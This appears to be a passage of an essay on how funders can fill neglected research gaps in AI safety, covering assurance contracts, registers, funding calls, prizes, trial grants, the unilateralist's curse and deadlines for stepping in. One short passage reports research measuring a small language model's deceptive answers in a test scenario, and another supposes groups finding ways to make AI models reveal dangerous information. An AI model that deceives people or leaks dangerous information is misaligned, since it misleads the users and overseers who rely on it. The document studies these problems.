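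If a foundation offered this bonus on its $3 million project and attracted pledges of only $2 million, it would owe $400,000 and have no records. That risk may be useful. *Signaling Quality* (Cason, Tabarrok and Zubrickas, 2025) shows that offering a bonus can signal to backers that a project is good, presumably because an organiser who expects to fail can't afford one.

Three foundations that know one another don't need a bonus, since each can sign a letter promising $1 million if the other two do the same. Researchers can make similar promises. Suppose an economist, a lawyer and an AI researcher could design a tax together but would achieve nothing separately. Each can agree to start once all three have agreed, so none of them risks leaving a good job for a team that never forms.

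### A name and a list

When capable researchers are each waiting for another to do a job, the cheapest remedy is to assign it to one of them. In the volunteer's dilemma, this did more good than recruiting another volunteer. A research field has no manager to assign work, but a funder can do so with a grant that names a person, a result and a date. A research institute can write the job into someone's contract.

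Once a funder names someone to fill a gap, everyone else stops looking at it. If that person falls ill, loses interest or takes a job at an AI company, the gap may be worse than before, because it looks filled. The funder can guard against this by naming a second person to read the work after six months and take over if it has stalled.

A public register does something similar for a whole field by listing who is working on which question. Its value depends on how many people are ready to use it. In the earlier example, 15 volunteers choosing at random among 50 questions left about 37 untouched. With a register, they could all choose different questions, which would still leave 35 untouched. With 50 volunteers, random choice would leave about 18 questions untouched and a register could reduce that to zero. A small field like gradual disempowerment mostly needs more people, and a register will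 help it more once it has grown.

An entry should expire unless its owner renews it, because the owner may become unavailable. It should also record why nobody is working on a question. A researcher who reads that nobody has tried it may decide to start, and one who reads that two people tried for a year and found no usable data can contact them first. Without that information, a list of empty topics may do harm, since some readers will assume the topics are worthless.

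GiveWell decided against publishing a running total of donations, because donors would have used it to offset one another's gifts. It announced only when a charity had as much money as it could use. Offsetting is less of a problem among researchers who share an aim, because the register is meant to help them move to another question when they see that one is taken.

### Paying scientists to change topic

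A topic is often neglected because hardly anyone wants to work on it. Funders usually respond with a call for proposals, in which they name a topic and invite applications. People then know that there is money for the topic and that somebody takes it seriously.

Myers (2020), in *The Elasticity of Science*, studied how scientists responded to such calls from the US National Institutes of Health and found that even a small change of direction takes a lot of money. According to the abstract of his working paper, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018), moving a scientist by one standard deviation takes an extra $1 million a year, four times the usual funds. Dinerstein (2019), in *How Do We Redirect Scientific Investigation?*, illustrates a change of roughly this size with a researcher working on a vaccine for one virus who starts on a vaccine for another, using the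 same animals and approach.

Scientists mostly apply to funding calls that are already close to their work. According to the American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020), being among the 1% of scientists closest to a call's topic had about 100 times as much effect on whether they applied as being at the 80th percentile. The size of the award mattered much less. Dinerstein adds that many of the scientists who did change topics returned to their old interests when the grant ended.

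Myers's published paper finds that targeted calls attracted more productive scientists, which may more than make up for the extra cost. His cost figures come from biomedical research, where a new topic can require new equipment and animals. An economist who needs only data and a computer would probably switch topics for less money.

The foundation should therefore start with people whose current work is close to the neglected topic. A political scientist who already records how parliaments vote could add a few questions about who drafted the bill and who could have stopped it, whereas a researcher who studies the internal workings of models would have to learn a new field. Students who haven't chosen a topic are even easier to attract, since they have less to give up.

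Calls for proposals also take up the time of the people they are meant to help. Schweiger, Barnett and colleagues (2024), in *The Costs of Competition in Distributing Scarce Research Funds*, report that a proposal takes 25 to 50 days to write. With success rates between 10% and 25%, that is 100 to 500 days of work for each funded project. If a call in AI safety drew 200 proposals at 25 days each, applicants would spend about 22 working years on them, in a field with some 600 technical researchers.

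A short first stage saves most of that time, but it may screen out the most unusual applicants. Schweiger and colleagues describe a study of the European Research Council that found a bias against applicants with a history of risky research, which was strongest in the first round, when the panel saw only a brief description and a CV. Reviewers also often disagree with one another, and they are better at separating sound proposals from flawed ones than at ranking the best. A funder looking for neglected ideas could fund a proposal that one reviewer loves and the others find merely sound, instead of averaging scores, which favours proposals everybody likes.

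### Prizes, novelty and secure salaries

A prize rewards work after it has succeeded. *Scientific prizes and the extraordinary growth of scientific topics* (Jin, Ma and Uzzi, 2021) used data on more than 11,000 topics to compare prizewinning topics with similar ones that hadn't won. In the five to ten years after a prize, the winning topics produced 40% more papers and gained 37% more newcomers than the similar topics. Changes in funding didn't account for the growth. It was larger when the prize was for recent research, belonged to a single discipline or came with money.

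Some of this growth might have happened anyway, because committees like to reward topics that are about to take off, and matching on past data can't fully correct for this. Perhaps ten economists take gradual disempowerment seriously, so an annual prize would soon run out of winners, though a single prize for the first usable measure of human influence might attract people from neighbouring fields. Public credit alone is probably a weaker incentive than a prize, since it made little difference in the experiment with eager volunteers once helping became expensive.

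Funders also have to decide how far from existing work they want researchers to go. *A Quest for Knowledge* (Carnehl and Schneider, 2022) models questions as points along a line, where neighbouring questions have similar answers. Each discovery answers one question and improves people's guesses about those nearby. Answering a question very close to what people already know adds little, while answering one very far away does little to improve guesses about the questions in between. The immediate benefit is greatest at a middling distance, and researchers choose their questions with this in mind because their rewards depend on that benefit.

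A more distant discovery, which Carnehl and Schneider call a moonshot, can still be better in the long run. Later researchers can work on the questions between it and the older knowledge, and are more likely to succeed because they have a known answer on each side. In the model, a funder should encourage moonshots if it is patient and research costs are moderate.

Paying the researcher's costs isn't enough to bring this about. Even if research were free to her, she would still choose the question with the best immediate reward, so the funder has to promise something extra for a distant success. A funder may therefore want to offer both a salary, which lets a political scientist work harder on the question she would have chosen anyway, and a prize, which can lead her to choose a more unusual one.

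The condition about patience is a problem for AI safety, because a moonshot is useful only if there is time to answer the questions it skipped. Automated researchers could answer them quickly, if they become good enough. A conceptual account of what counts as human influence might then be worth having now, even if no one can use it for several years.

Secure salaries can also ease the fear that an unusual topic will end a career. Schweiger and colleagues cite a life sciences study in which programmes that rewarded long-term success produced more breakthroughs than short grants with fixed deliverables. Dinerstein reports that scientists drift back when an award ends, which is another reason to fund them for longer. Paying an economist $200,000 a year for five years costs $1 million, and if the topic proves hopeless after eighteen months, the funder has little control over the remaining money.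 The funder can limit the loss by promising the salary to the economist and letting her change topics.

### What AI safety funders have tried

Coefficient Giving opened a call in February 2025 that offered about $40 million for technical safety research in 21 areas. Applicants began with a 300-word expression of interest, so applying took little effort at first. Its grantmakers later decided to close an open call and look for people themselves. This fits Myers's results, since advertising money for a topic does little if nobody's work is close enough to it for them to apply.

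In July 2025 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies risks from advanced AI, launched the Alignment Project with more than £15 million from governments, companies and charities. It offers grants of up to £1 million, and its research agenda describes alignment problems in terms that specialists in other fields already use, such as complexity theory, game theory and cognitive science. This is a sensible way to make it easier for researchers to switch to alignment, since a complexity theorist, for example, can find problems similar to those she already works on. Because the funders pool their money, they also don't have to wait for one another to act.

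AE Studio, a software consultancy of about 150 people, searched directly for neglected ideas. It reasoned that alignment research had explored only a small part of the possible approaches, and that the popular ones might all be stuck on solutions that are better than similar ones but not the best overall. It listed ten alternatives, offered small prizes for other people's suggestions, and planned to search a large collection of alignment papers for topics that few of them covered.

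If ten long shots each have a 5% chance of working and fail for unrelated reasons, the chance that at least one works is about 40%. If they share a flaw, the chance may be little better than 5%. Several items on AE Studio's list depend on reading signals from the brain, so they could easily fail for the same reason.

The list does give reasons for the neglect in at least one case. AE Studio wanted to learn how the brain produces empathy and cooperation and build something similar into AI. It suggested that researchers had overlooked this because most came from mathematics and computer science, and because they confused learning from the brain with assuming that AI will resemble it. A neglected idea is much more promising when there is an explanation for its neglect. AE Studio's researchers later trained a small language model to represent itself and others in similar ways, and its deceptive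 answers in a test scenario fell from about 74% to 17%. The result shows that the idea deserved a trial, but not that it would work on a system that has something to gain by deceiving people.

Counting grants or papers can't show whether any of these programmes filled gaps. Comparing applicants who narrowly succeeded with those who narrowly missed out, as suggested for the MATS training programme, would work here too, but the 2025 calls are too recent for that. Those calls also concentrated on technical research, so the political scientist with her voting records would have struggled to fit into either.

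### Leaving some gaps alone

A funder who looks for neglected topics will find many that people abandoned for good reasons. Suppose the funder finds 100 neglected topics, of which ten are worth funding. Reviewers recognise a good topic 80% of the time and mistake a poor one for a good one 20% of the time. They approve eight good topics and 18 poor ones, so more than two-thirds of the money goes to poor topics, even though the reviewers are fairly accurate.

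Small trial grants greatly reduce the cost per good topic. If a full grant costs 20 units, funding all 26 topics costs 520, or 65 per good topic. If the funder first gives each topic a trial grant of 1 unit and then reviews it again with the same accuracy, about ten topics survive, of which about six are good. The total cost is 226, or about 35 per good topic. The second review helps only if it uses the trial's results, because reviewers who just reread the original proposal will repeat their mistakes.

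Ending a poor research topic gets harder with time. Schweiger and colleagues warn that scientists and organisations that have committed themselves to a fruitless idea keep defending it. A funder that creates a field should expect the researchers in it to ask for more money whether or not they have found anything.

In these examples, a mistake wastes the funder's money and other people can ignore the result, but some mistakes hurt everyone. Suppose ten groups independently discover a way to make AI models reveal dangerous information, and each considers publishing it as a warning. If publishing would do more harm than good, and each group has a 10% chance of misjudging this, there is a 65% chance that at least one publishes.

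Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg named this the unilateralist's curse in a 2016 paper. It affects people who share the same good aims, because the decision falls to whoever is most optimistic about acting. As in the volunteer's dilemma, one person's act settles the matter for everyone, but here the act is harmful and somebody is too likely to do it.

Other people's restraint is therefore evidence against publishing, if they have considered the question. Suppose a group starts with no idea whether publishing a method is safe, and its judgement is right 90% of the time. If it judges publication safe, it can be 90% confident. If it then learns that two equally reliable groups independently judged publication harmful, its confidence should fall to 10%. If those two groups had never considered the method, its confidence should stay at 90%.

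Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg suggest that people in this position talk to one another before acting, or act only if most of the group agrees. Waiting for agreement has a drawback, since a majority can be wrong and new ideas usually start with a minority. Waiting makes sense for acts that others can't undo, such as releasing a hacking tool or publishing a dangerous method. It can also make sense for lobbying. AE Studio lists lobbying governments to fund alignment research among its neglected approaches, but warns that a naive attempt could badly damage AI safety policy. Someone who wants to record how parliaments vote doesn't need to wait for agreement, because if the dataset is bad, others can still make a better one.

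### Setting a date to step in

A funder that expects others to deal with a gap can turn the expectation into a plan by writing down the answers to four questions. For the records of human decisions, they might look like this:

1. **Who will act?** A national statistical office. The funder asks the office whether it sees the records as its job. "Economists" or "the government" is too vague to check.
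2. **By when?** The funder needs a usable baseline by the end of 2030. Collecting it takes two years, and making a grant and hiring a team takes another. Somebody has to commit by the end of 2027.
3. **How would one know?** The office has a budget for the work and has put somebody in charge of it. A speech or a strategy paper doesn't count.
4. **What happens if it doesn't act?** Nobody else collects the records, and no one can reconstruct them later. If twenty universities would have collected most of them anyway, the gap matters much less.

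The funder then schedules a check for the end of 2027 and assigns it to one employee, who has the authority to spend the money. If nobody is assigned, the funder's staff can each leave the check to the others.

Waiting until the date is often better than acting at once. Suppose the funder is 80% confident that the statistical office will commit by then. Waiting has an 80% chance of saving the funder $3 million, an average saving of $2.4 million. It also has a 20% chance of making the funder start a year late and lose a year of records. The funder should wait unless those records are worth more than $12 million. If it is only 50% confident, the threshold falls to $3 million. These figures assume that somebody checks on the date whether the office has committed. If nobody checks, the chance of losing the whole baseline is 20% in the first case and 50% in the second.

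In the meantime, it can also fund a trial that records the decisions of one parliament and a few companies, for perhaps $100,000. The trial would preserve part of the baseline even if the office never acts, and the office could reuse the methods if it does.

If the foundation announces the date, the statistical office has a reason to wait until it passes, since the foundation will then pay. If the foundation keeps the date secret, other funders won't know when it will step in, and they may be waiting too. The foundation can avoid most of this by promising to contribute a set share at any time, say half the cost, and the other half only if the date passes and it has found no partner. The office then gains by moving first, because it can start at once with half the money and design the records to suit itself.

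When the date arrives and the office has produced nothing, the employee should ask why before spending the $3 million. If the office ran out of money or never got round to the work, the foundation should pay. If the office's statisticians spent six months on the problem and concluded that companies would falsify the records, the foundation should drop the companies and pay for the parliaments.
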